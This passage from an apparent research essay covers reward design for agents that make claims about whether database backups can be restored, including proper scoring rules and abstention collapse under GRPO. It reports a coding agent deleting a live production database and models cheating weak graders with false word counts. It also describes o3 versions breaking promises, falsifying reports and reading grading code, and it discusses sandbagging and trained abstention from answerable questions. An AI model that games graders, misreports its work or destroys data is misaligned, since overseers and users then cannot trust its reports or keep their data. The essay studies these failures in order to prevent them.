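Some losses shouldn't be offset by good results elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes sorting criteria into groups and giving a group credit only if all its criteria hold. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. With this method, the score on the physicians' criteria was 36.8 instead of 26.0, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. This is partly because the group scores are added together, so a good result in one group can still offset a failure in another.

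An all-or-nothing rule works better on individual items than on a whole backup. Applied to a whole backup, it would be another hard threshold, and losing one invoice out of 500 would lower the score as much as losing all of them. Applied to individual items, it could count an invoice as recovered only if its file matches the original, its order is back in the database, and the order still points to the right file. If 490 of the 500 invoices meet all three conditions, the environment scores recovery for that class as 98%, and restoring orders without their invoice files does not raise it.

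The third condition covers errors that counting rows and files would miss. Orders refer to customers by number, so a restore that renumbers the customers can attach every order to the wrong person while returning the right number of rows. ReviveDB (2026), a backup vendor announcing its own product, adds that row counts don't reveal when a restore has lost a constraint or an access policy. A constraint is a rule the database enforces, such as requiring each order to belong to an existing customer. ReviveDB therefore restores each backup and compares it with an inventory of the source that also covers constraints, indexes, triggers and permissions. The announcement gives no figures on how often restores lose these things, but the designers of an environment can deliberately introduce such a loss and test whether their comparison detects it.

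Everything else depends on a few items. Supabase's daily backups, for example, left out the passwords of custom database accounts, so customers had to reset them after a restore. If the shop's website uses such an account and the agent's procedure doesn't include resetting the password, the functional score for orders should be zero, even though the rows count as recovered.

### How old the copy is and how long the restore takes

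A restore can return every order, but only as it stood last week. NIST's guide defines the recovery point objective (RPO) as the point in time before a disruption to which data can be recovered, which depends on how much data loss the business process can tolerate. People often express it as a length of time. Supabase described its daily backups as suitable for projects willing to lose up to 24 hours of data, and said its more frequent log-based backups limit the loss to two minutes.

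The shop's dump was an hour old when the deletion began at 10:00, so it meets an RPO of one hour but not one of 15 minutes. The order refunded at 9:30 is still marked as paid in the dump.

The environment has to avoid penalizing the same loss twice. If it compares the dump with the data as it stood at 10:00, the refunded order counts as a mismatch, and a separate score for the copy's age penalizes that loss again. It is cleaner to compare the restored rows with a record of the data at the time stated in the claim, and to score the age separately. For "recoverable as of 9:00", the environment needs to keep a reference state from 9:00 as well as one from just before the deletion.

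Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests included a small example of a restore that returned an old copy. One of their web forms saved a checkpoint after the first edit to a draft but not after later ones. When they closed the tab and reopened the address, all three browsers brought back only the first edit. A test that checked only whether the form contained any text would have passed.

NIST's guide treats time similarly. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest a part of the system can stay unavailable before the effect on the rest of the system and the business becomes unacceptable. The maximum tolerable downtime is the total outage the owner will accept for a whole business process. The RTO normally has to be shorter, because staff may need time to reprocess data after the system returns. If the shop can stay closed for four hours and re-entering the morning's orders takes one hour,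 the restore has to finish within three.

These objectives are thresholds too, but they come from the owner's needs, so it is fair to test a claim that a restore will meet one as true or false. The environment should record the measured time with the verdict, because an 11-minute restore and a two-day restore both miss a ten-minute objective. A restore time measured in a small sandbox is also a poor guide to how long a large system would take. Supabase warned that a project is inaccessible during a restore and that the downtime grows with the size of the database.

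Work done after the backup also needs its own score. In the earlier test, where one order was added and another shipped after the backup, a procedure that replaces the whole database still gets 9,999 of 10,001 rows right, or 99.98%. Its separate score for later changes would be 0 of 2, because it preserves neither.

### One percentage or several claims

The environment can compare the measured fraction, *m*, with the fraction the agent claimed, *c*. A simple measure of the difference is the squared error, (*c* − *m*)². Squaring makes large errors count for much more than small ones. A claim off by 10 percentage points has a squared error of 0.01, and one off by 50 points has a squared error of 0.25. Squaring also discards the direction of the error, so the environment should record whether the agent claimed too much or too little.

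The table shows this error for four reports about the shop's dump. The first two columns of numbers compare one overall percentage with the measured result. The last column compares the claims about orders and invoices separately and averages the two errors.

| The agent's report | Overall, by item count | Overall, equal weights | Separate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders and all invoices are recoverable | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
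| 95.2% of the orders and 95.2% of the invoices are recoverable | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| All orders and no invoices are recoverable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All invoices and no orders are recoverable | 0.82 | 0 | 1 |

The false claim about "everything" scores almost perfectly by item count. The second report scores perfectly by that measure, although an owner who believed it would expect to find 476 invoices. With equal weights, the last report scores as well as the accurate one because it claims 50% overall and 50% came back, even though it is wrong about every item. Only scoring the claims separately distinguishes the accurate report from the others.

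This holds beyond the shop's numbers, because in an overall percentage, claiming too much for one class can cancel claiming too little for another. If both averages use the same weights, the squared error of the overall figure never exceeds the weighted average of the squared errors for the separate classes. Merging the claims can therefore make an agent look more accurate, but never less.

A separate percentage for each class can still hide which items are missing. If 490 of 500 invoices were restored, the missing ten might be random or the ones that the tax office has asked for. Where this matters, the agent should name the missing items or give a rule for finding them, such as "invoices from before 2019". If it marks each item as recoverable or not, the average squared error is the share of items it got wrong. The task should define the classes in advance. Otherwise, an agent could split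 the orders into 20 easy classes, so that the invoices are only one class of 21.

### A production database partly recovered in July 2026

A real incident shows how little one can learn from a general statement about recovery. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post, describes how a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a personal web project. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the event to July 28.

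The developer had given the agent direct access to the database, hosted on Supabase. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database to work in, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding its structure from outdated instructions.

The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison settings, and its users, reviews and likes. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared because the outdated instructions didn't include them. Prisma apparently recreated the other 20 without their contents. Counting tables at that moment would have given a recovery of 20 out of 22, or 91%, even though the database was empty.

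The agent then told the developer that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. That was accurate about the live database, but it would have been false as a claim that the data was gone for good, because the developer got much of it back. Antipov writes that backups and data that survived elsewhere saved most of the information, although the developer still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. According to the AI Incident Database entry, most content was "later recovered or rebuilt".

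Neither account breaks "most" down by type of data. The 130 tool entries may have come back while the users' reviews didn't, or the reverse. "Recovered or rebuilt" also covers both data restored from a backup and data reassembled from other sources, and only the first is evidence that the backup worked. The developer could rewrite a tool entry from public information, but not a user's review. A report on a trial restore of that backup would have had to cover tool entries, comparison settings, users, reviews, likes, blog posts and access keys separately, and give the age of each restored copy.

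## Rewarding accurate claims

A sensible reward for the shop adds three terms for each rollout. The task term measures whether the agent cleared out the right orders and invoices. The backup term measures how much the trial restore recovered, and the accuracy term measures how well the agent's claims matched that result.

### When an honest admission costs points

Suppose the designers take the backup term from the agent's own report to avoid running a restore. Two agents finish the cleanup and make the same dump, which contains the orders but not the invoices. Orders and invoices carry equal weight. One agent reports that the invoices are missing, and the other reports that everything is safe.

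| Report | Task | Backup, from the report | Backup, from the restore | Accuracy | Total using the report | Total using the restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| False | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

When the backup term is based on the agent's report, a false claim gains half a point on that term and loses half a point on accuracy, so lying and honesty score the same. If the accuracy term carried any less weight, lying would score higher. When the backup term is based on the trial restore, both agents get half a point for the dump whatever they write, and the honest agent gets another half point for accuracy.

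An admission can also lower the agent's score if the judge that grades the task reads the final report. The warning about the invoices, for example, made a finished job sound unfinished. The designers should therefore hide the report from whatever grades the task and the backup.

### The Brier reward

Suppose the task requires the agent to state a probability *c* that the restore will succeed. Let *y* be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier reward is

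1 − (*y* − *c*)²

If the true probability of success is *p*, the agent earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² with probability *p* and 1 − *c*² otherwise. Its average reward is

*p*(1 − (1 − *c*)²) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

Once the backup exists, *p* is fixed and the agent can only change *c*. The last term is zero when *c* equals *p* and negative otherwise, so the agent does best by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule.

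If a backup restores successfully 60% of the time, an agent that states a 0.95 probability of success earns 0.9975 when the restore succeeds and 0.0975 when it fails, for an average of 0.6375. An agent that states 0.6 earns 0.84 or 0.64, for an average of 0.76. The difference between the averages, 0.1225, is the square of 0.35, the amount by which the first agent overstated the probability.

Squaring the error matters because the simpler reward 1 − |*y* − *c*| would train the agent to exaggerate its confidence. Under that reward, the agent that states 0.6 would average 0.52, while one that claims certainty would average 0.6.

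An agent can reasonably give a probability that a particular dump will restore, even though it either will or won't. As Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a predictor with limited information can be uncertain about an outcome that is already fixed. If an agent says "60%" about 100 different dumps, about 60 of them should restore.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions and state its confidence, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus the squared error of the confidence. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an average gap of 0.37 between stated confidence and actual success. The combined reward gave 62.1% accuracy and a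 gap of 0.03. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.21 with the combined reward and 0.46 with correctness alone. This is good evidence that the reward works for answering questions, but the experiments did not test it on claims about backups.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the formula above, alongside separate terms for a correct answer and the right format. Removing the formula made little difference and sometimes helped, though other terms in the reward also trained the model's confidence. So the Brier reward is convenient, but it may not be the only one that works.

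### Why accuracy alone doesn't produce good backups

An agent that always states the true probability *p* that its backup works earns 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) on average. This is 1 for a backup that always works, 0.76 for one that works 60% of the time, and 1 for no backup. Under the accuracy term alone, an agent would score higher by making no backup and saying so than by making one that might fail.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) found something similar in training, with an agent that writes down what it believes before each action. When the reward covered only the accuracy of those beliefs, the agent got 24.6% of one set of tasks right, compared with 24.5% without the training. On two other sets, its score fell from 18.2% to 14.6% and from 34.0% to 19.7%. Rewarding accurate beliefs did not teach the agent when to keep investigating and when to answer.

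Adding a backup term fixes the incentive, but the term needs at least as much weight as the accuracy term. Suppose a successful restore earns *b* points and the accuracy term is worth up to 1. With *b* = 1, an agent that states the true probability *p* averages 1 + *p*² points, so a better backup always earns more. With *b* = 0.5, a backup that works a quarter of the time averages 0.94 points, less than the 1 point for having none. The agent then scores higher by making a backup only if it works more than half the time.

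Even with equal weights, the lowest reward for a success equals the highest reward for a failure, an overlap that *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) identifies in training agents that use tools. In the shop, an agent that makes a perfect backup but says it has no chance of working gets 1 point, the same as an agent that makes no backup and says so. The researchers worried that this might make learning sensitive to the mix of training data, so they also tried cutting the weight of the accuracy term to a third. The perfect backup would then earn at least 1 point, and the missing one at most a third of a point.

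The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, makes the problem worse because its penalties have no limit. If an agent states 99.9% confidence and the restore fails, it gets about −6.9 under the logarithmic score but 0.002 under the Brier reward. Damani and colleagues show that adding the logarithmic score to a correctness reward can favour deliberately wrong answers, since a model can be sure they are wrong. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) tried this combination on maths problems in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*. The model often ended up refusing to answer and stating extremely low confidence. An agent in the shop could similarly make no backup and truthfully report that nothing is recoverable.

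### Agents that always sound certain

A good scoring formula can't train an agent to state 60% confidence if the agent never does so. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and the models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. If an agent states 95% in every attempt in a group, GRPO can't reinforce 60%, even if 60% would have scored better.

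Training with the combined reward reduced overconfidence on average, but the model didn't get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues moved it from an easier maths test to a harder one, its success rate fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. The equivalent in the shop would be an agent that states 80% confidence in every backup because 80% of them work. Its confidence would be accurate overall, but it wouldn't help an owner who wants to know whether one particular dump works.

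Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples first. They collected 50 attempts at each question and gave each attempt a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that attempt's own result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If 30 of 50 backups of the shop restored successfully, the successful ones would get a target of 0.8 and the failed ones 0.3. They then used equal numbers of examples for every target value. On 16 benchmarks of maths and general reasoning, this fine-tuning reduced calibration errors with all five training methods they tried and left accuracy about the same.

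### Which part of the rollout earns which reward

GRPO normally gives the same score to every token (a short piece of text) that a model generates in a rollout. Training therefore reinforces both the commands that made the backup and the sentence that describes it, or discourages both.

Suppose four agents complete the cleanup. Two of them save everything, and two forget the invoices. Each states a probability that every order and invoice can be restored. The last three columns of the table show how far each score is above or below the group's average. (The task term is the same for all four, so the table leaves it out.)

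| Backup | Stated probability | Backup score | Accuracy score | One score for the whole rollout | Separate score for the work | Separate score for the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (two rollouts) | 95% | 1 | 0.9975 | +0.725 | +0.5 | +0.225 |
| No invoices | 5% | 0 | 0.9975 | −0.275 | −0.5 | +0.225 |
| No invoices | 95% | 0 | 0.0975 | −1.175 | −0.5 | −0.675 |

With one score, training makes the accurate warning in the third rollout less likely, because the agent's backup was poor. It discourages the false report more strongly, so training over many groups should still favor honesty, but the signal is noisy. With separate scores, training discourages the bad backup and encourages the warning about it.

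Pavlenko and colleagues test this kind of separation on maths problems, with one score for the solution and another for the statement of confidence. An agent with a complete backup can earn a high accuracy score just by sounding sure, so they compare confidence statements only among attempts with the same outcome. In the table, that would mean comparing the two "no invoices" reports. Their average accuracy score is 0.5475, so the honest one gets +0.45 and the false one −0.45.

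On a 3-billion-parameter model, this method cut the gap between confidence and success from 0.059 to 0.030, compared with the single combined reward of Damani and colleagues. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 67.9% instead of 68.7%. On larger models the two methods were about equal. The comparison within a group of attempts becomes unreliable when nearly all of them have the same outcome. The method also needs a clear boundary between the work and the report. Fixed fields for backup claims provide that boundary, but an agent blurs it if it writes "the dump is safe" in the middle of its work.

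Training also has to credit the backup score to the right actions. In a rollout of 50 commands, perhaps one determined whether the invoices could be restored. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that finds such actions. It restores saved states from just before and just after a stretch of the rollout, then lets the agent continue eight times from each. If the continuations from the later state do better, the actions in between get extra credit. Suppose the shop's agent ends up with a complete backup in three of eight continuations from before it copied the invoice folder, and in all eight from afterwards. The copying evidently mattered, so it would get extra credit. The environment already takes snapshots for the trial restore, so it has part of what the method needs, but nobody appears to have tried this on backups.

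### Claims before and after the action

A claim made before the deletion is more useful to the owner, who can still stop it. But if the accuracy reward also applies to the agent's later actions, the agent can act to make its claim come true. This is good if the agent says "recoverable" and then takes more care over the backup, but the agent can also earn the full accuracy reward by saying "not recoverable" and then making no backup, which is much less desirable.

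*Confidence Before Answering* (2026) addresses the same problem in training models to state their confidence before they answer a question. If training targets accuracy first and then confidence, the model may improve its confidence score by changing its answers, for example by refusing or being evasive. The paper proposes training both at once, applying the accuracy reward only to the answer and the confidence reward only to the confidence statement.

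Trial restores also prevent the agent from changing the verdict after it makes a claim, provided the environment carries out the planned deletion in a copy made at the moment of the claim. The agent could still have neglected the backup before then, so trial restores don't replace the backup term.

A claim made after the action comes too late to save the data, but it is easier to train on. The backup's result is already fixed, so if the accuracy reward applies only to the report, an agent can increase that reward only by reporting more accurately. It makes sense to require claims both before and after the action, because the owner can use an early warning to prevent a loss and a final report to learn what data is left.

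These separations are imperfect because the same model weights produce the work and the report, so training one can change the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest reporter in a small set of extra weights, which stay switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter then can't affect the main model's behaviour, so it also can't make the main model's own messages to the owner more honest.

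### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the largest published test of a separate honesty reward. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request and then, when asked, wrote a "confession" that listed the instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether it followed each one, and noted any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scored the confession for honesty alone. The confession could not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated and admitted it kept the reward for cheating and earned another for the admission.

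OpenAI tested the model in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, in 11 of the 12 evaluations the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. OpenAI's headline figure is an average false-negative rate of 4.4%.

That figure is the probability, averaged over the evaluations, that the model broke an instruction and also failed to confess. It is therefore a share of all responses, not of the violations. A rate of 4.4% would mean that a model failed to confess 5.5% of its violations if it broke instructions in 80% of its responses, but 44% of them if it broke instructions in only 10%.

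Across five evaluations of hallucination, meaning invented facts, the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of responses and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it failed to confess about 7% of its hallucinations. In another 11% of responses, it confessed to a hallucination that hadn't happened. That is about a fifth of the responses that contained no hallucination. An agent with the same error rate would quite often tell the shop's owner that a sound backup was broken.

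The training judge was a language model that had no record of the correct answers and didn't restore anything, so the model may have learned to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, lying might again work half the time, but the model can show exactly how it cheated, which the judge can easily check. Honesty earns more reward if an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time.

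One experiment supports this. OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions on a task that required sentences of exact lengths. The model learned to trick the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. Yet its confessions became more accurate during training and eventually disclosed nearly all of its failures.

The argument is weaker for honest mistakes. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its error. The shop's agent may never have noticed that the invoices were outside the database, in which case it couldn't confess to the gap. A trial restore would still reveal the gap, and the low score would give the agent a reason to check next time.

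OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept, trained with relatively little computing power, and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. In a later analysis with improved training, Barak and colleagues found that the model more often said outright that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where the model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it was trying to avoid a high score. The researchers also warn that a model may be honest only about what people think to ask, which is another reason to ask for a claim about every table and folder the agent changed.

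### Whether honesty carries over to new situations

No training environment can include every kind of database and backup, so the value of this training depends on how well it transfers to those left out. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) gives some reason for hope. It trained models to admit factual mistakes, using only 770 examples, and they became more likely to admit, under questioning, to hidden goals researchers had given them in complex agent tasks.

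In its 2025 research on eliciting honesty, Anthropic also trained models to report their own deception. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% across five settings not in the training data, three of which used models that the researchers had explicitly trained to lie.

The gains seem to depend on training the model in situations where it would otherwise have been dishonest. In its main experiment, *Spilling the Beans* trained the model to give false answers half the time and then to admit them. Training only the admissions, without the false answers, had almost no effect on later tests because the model was already admitting its errors every time.

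For backups, this suggests that a thousand sandboxes with obviously sound dumps would teach an agent little. The designers should look for tasks where the untrained agent misreports, such as the shop with the missing invoices, and concentrate on those.

It is less clear that a special place for honest reports helps. The Anthropic team tried training models to be honest inside a marked section of their output, but none of the attempts did better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it to use that section. OpenAI's results are more encouraging, but its model already confessed fairly well before the training, and its tests put little direct pressure on the model to lie in the confession itself.

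Follow-up results from 2026 are mixed. In August, researchers at Anthropic reported that models fine-tuned to detect lies did well on the kinds of lie in their training data. On other kinds, they barely beat models given only instructions, and larger models given instructions often beat them. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a forum post from July, describes training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. Training on true reasoning usually had nearly the same effects, and even training on statements that contradicted the models' existing knowledge had only weak effects on unrelated tests of dishonesty. Training models to be honest about one subject may likewise do little for their honesty about others.

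These studies give reason to expect that an agent trained on shop databases would report somewhat more accurately on other backups. They don't show how much more, because none of them involved training on the results of restores or testing claims about backups. They also don't show that an agent trained in a sandbox would report more accurately on a company's live server. An agent could also become more willing to admit doubt without getting better at noticing that the invoices are missing.

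### Learning to please the grader

An agent might learn to report accurately because its users need accurate reports, or it might learn to work out what its grader rewards and provide that. As long as the grader rewards accuracy, the two agents behave identically, so training rewards them equally.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow their grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents described the reverse. If a model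 follows its grader, the two copies should behave differently.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its work. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader's coding style preferences also grew during training.

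The experiment used unfinished models without safety training, and the researchers set up the conflict on purpose, so the 87% figure doesn't estimate how often a released model would lie. The experiment does show that a model can look honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty. With trial restores, an agent can see very clearly what the grader rewards. An agent that learned to work for that reward might be careful about its backups in every sandbox but careless on a real server, where it expects nobody to run a restore.

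Better checking doesn't fully solve this. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers that its evaluator would judge true. Suppose the trial restores only ever simulate mistaken deletions, and the agent knows that its dump is on the same disk as the original. Asked whether the data would survive a disk failure, an honest agent would say no, but one that had learned to predict the test result might say yes. The theorem doesn't show that this outcome is likely.

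The designers can at least make it harder for an agent to tailor its answers to the grader. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts on some tests, which is another reason to keep the restore script and the comparison program out of the sandbox. Varying the simulated losses would also leave an agent fewer ways to pass the test without telling the truth. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a wider range of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking, because an agent that predicts each grader correctly still gets full marks.

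Their method could also test the finished agent. The designers would train one copy on documents saying graders prefer confident reports about backups and users prefer accurate ones, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. Both copies would then work on the shop. If the first copy vouched for the missing invoices and the second didn't, the agent's accuracy would depend on what it thought the grader wanted. Telling the agent what the grader prefers would be a weaker test, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such a statement as a trap and choose the answer that makes them look good.

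## Agents that avoid making claims

An agent can avoid false claims about backups by abstaining, which means declining to make a claim or saying that it can't tell. Abstention lowers the agent's coverage, the share of cases calling for a definite claim in which the agent makes one. If an agent's claims are always right but its coverage is 5%, the shop's owner has to guess about the other 95% of cases.

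### When silence pays

Suppose a true claim earns 1 point, a false one loses λ points, and silence earns nothing. If a backup restores with probability *p*, claiming that it will restore earns on average

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

The average score per claim is above zero only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ), a threshold known as Chow's rule. At λ = 3, the threshold is 75%. An agent whose backups restore 70% of the time would average −0.2 points per claim, so it would score higher by making no claim.

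Chow's rule makes sense if the agent can tell good backups from poor ones. Suppose that out of every 100 backups, 60 are good and restore 90% of the time, while 40 are poor and restore 40% of the time. The overall rate is still 70%. The agent does best by vouching only for the good backups, which averages 0.36 points per task. Vouching for every backup averages −0.2, and vouching for none averages 0. An agent that starts by vouching for every backup can therefore raise its score by vouching for none, and training may never teach it to vouch only for the good ones.

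### How training can silence sound claims

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that this can happen under certain conditions when a model makes a single choice between answering and abstaining. Here is how the process would work in the shop.

Let *a* be the probability that the agent makes a claim. The model computes *a* from an internal score, and training changes *a* by changing that score. The reward pushes on the score with a strength of

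*a*(1 − *a*) × (average points for a claim)

When the agent makes claims half the time, *a*(1 − *a*) is 0.25, but this falls to about 0.001 when the agent makes them one time in a thousand. An agent that has nearly stopped making claims therefore learns almost nothing about whether it should make them.

At the start, the poor backups lower the score and the good ones raise it. If the agent had a separate score for each backup, it would learn the right choice for each. But a language model uses much of the same computation for every decision, so what it learns from one backup affects its decisions about the others. The poor backups have the stronger effect because false claims carry such a large penalty, and the agent becomes less likely to vouch for good backups too.

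Many training runs penalize the agent for drifting away from the original model, usually with a KL penalty. This penalty ought to prevent this, but its pull on the score contains the same factor, *a*(1 − *a*), so it weakens as the agent stops making claims.

The total penalty for never making a claim is also limited. If the original agent makes claims in 88% of cases, the KL penalty is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, times the anchor's strength. At a strength of 0.05, the top of the range that Che and colleagues call typical, the penalty is about 0.11 points per task. The shop's agent avoids losing 0.18 points per task by making no claims, so it still gains a net 0.07 points per task.

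The designers may not notice anything wrong, because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like steady improvement on a chart.

GRPO can add another problem if it divides scores by their standard deviation, because this can cancel the effect of a larger penalty for false claims. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, seven make no claim and one makes a false claim. The false claim scores −3 at λ = 3 and −9 at λ = 9, but after GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, it scores −2.65 in both cases. A true claim in an otherwise silent group scores +2.65, so the penalty for a false claim is now only as large as the reward for a true one.

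This moves the threshold from 75% to 50%. Once claims are rare, GRPO encourages the agent to vouch for a backup that restores 60% of the time, although the designers chose λ = 3 to discourage that. For backups between the two thresholds, how often the agent makes claims depends on the group size instead of λ. Leaving out the division brings back the intended penalty, but it doesn't prevent the agent from gradually ceasing to make claims.

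### Silent models that still knew the answers

Che and colleagues tested this on short factual questions with Qwen2.5 models, using a training method without the division. The model's first word had to mark whether it was answering or refusing. The training data mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, so that answering everything lost points on average.

The researchers then measured how likely the model was to answer 500 other questions that it could answer correctly. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. The model had not forgotten the answers, since it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to respond.

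The researchers identified the cause with a control run in which they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000.

A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, had also stopped answering by step 10. It stayed that way for about 6,000 steps and then partly recovered, with an average answering probability of 65%. This was a single run, and few designers would continue a run that showed no sign of recovery for that long.

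The collapse requires three conditions, and removing any one prevents it in the models that the proof covers:

- Answering everything loses points on average.
- The model decides whether to answer using a shared signal with a limited range, so that a change for one question affects others.
- Abstaining is a separate action that the model can choose.

The shop's designers can check the first condition before training by measuring how often the untrained agent's claims are true. If 70% of them are true, claiming is worthwhile on average for any λ below about 2.3. This may explain why earlier projects that used λ = 1 reduced false answers without runaway refusals.

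A fixed field with the options "recoverable" and "can't tell" closely resembles the choice in these experiments. The experiments didn't test free-form refusals, such as a vague paragraph in a final report. They also used only one family of models, and the researchers built the training mix to meet the first condition, so the results don't show how often the collapse would happen in ordinary training.

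### Honesty Is a Race

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a more general choice between an answer that a program can check and one that it can't. In the paper's code task, the model reads a Python function and decides whether it contains a bug. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the function fail. It earns *r* points if a test confirms the failure and nothing otherwise. If it answers "correct", it earns *b* points without a check. The paper also includes a similar task built from logic puzzles and a third built from school arithmetic, in which the unchecked answer is "I don't know".

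For backups, the checked answer would be "restorable by this procedure", which a trial restore can confirm, and the unchecked answer would be "I cannot vouch for it", which no restore can refute. This is an inference, because none of the experiments involved backups.

#### The basic comparison

If the checked answer succeeds with probability *p*, it earns *pr* on average, while the unchecked answer always earns *b*. GRPO reinforces whichever earns more, so the agent should keep giving the checked answer when *pr*/*b* is above 1. Suppose the shop gives 1 point for a confirmed restore and 0.6 for "I cannot vouch for it". With a 70% success rate, the ratio is 1.17, and the agent should keep making claims. If the reward for not vouching rises to 0.8, the ratio falls to 0.875, and the agent should learn to stop vouching.

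Chow's rule is a special case. Adding λ to every reward has no effect in GRPO, because the group's average rises by the same amount. The reward is then λ for silence and 1 + λ for a true claim, so the ratio is *p*(1 + λ)/λ. For the shop's agent at λ = 3, the ratio is 0.93.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this comparison in seven setups, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 did not collapse either.

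#### Why it is a race

Checked answers survived in those runs because the model got better at producing them during training. When the ratio is below 1, GRPO makes checked answers rarer, but the model still learns from the remaining ones how to produce answers that pass. If *p* rises enough before checked answers disappear, the ratio rises above 1 and they become more common again.

To test this explanation, the researchers created a "lottery" that rewarded checked answers at random, at the model's original success rate. The average reward was the same as with the real check at first, but the model could not increase it by improving. The researchers compared nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold. Of the nine runs with the real check, five survived, two were undecided and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed.

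The margin for recovery is narrow. On the easier logic puzzles, all four checked runs at a ratio of 0.95 recovered, one of two did at 0.93, and none did at 0.80. The two runs at 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps, so nobody could have told during those steps which one would recover.

This is a good argument for using real restores to score claims. A grader that approved 70% of claims whether or not the backups worked would act like the lottery. A shop agent might also improve faster than these models did, because it can test its own dump before claiming that it works, but nobody has measured this.

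#### The early dip and the upper limit

Whether the ratio is above or below 1 indicates where a run is likely to end, but the run can move in the other direction at first. The table shows one run at each ratio with a 3-billion-parameter coding model. Before training, the model called 66% of buggy programs buggy and 80% of correct programs correct.

| *pr*/*b* | Buggy programs called buggy, lowest point | Buggy programs called buggy, step 100 | Correct programs called correct, step 100 |
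|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 50% | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 87% | 93% | 45% |

At 1.25, the model stopped reporting bugs altogether before it began to recover. This happened because the training mix included correct programs, and learning to answer "correct" on those made the model give the same answer on buggy programs.

Bottman and Oblomkov express this as a stricter condition for the checked answer to become more common at a given step:

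*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + κ, where κ = *s* × (*W*ₒ × *c*) ÷ (*W*ₜ × *b*)

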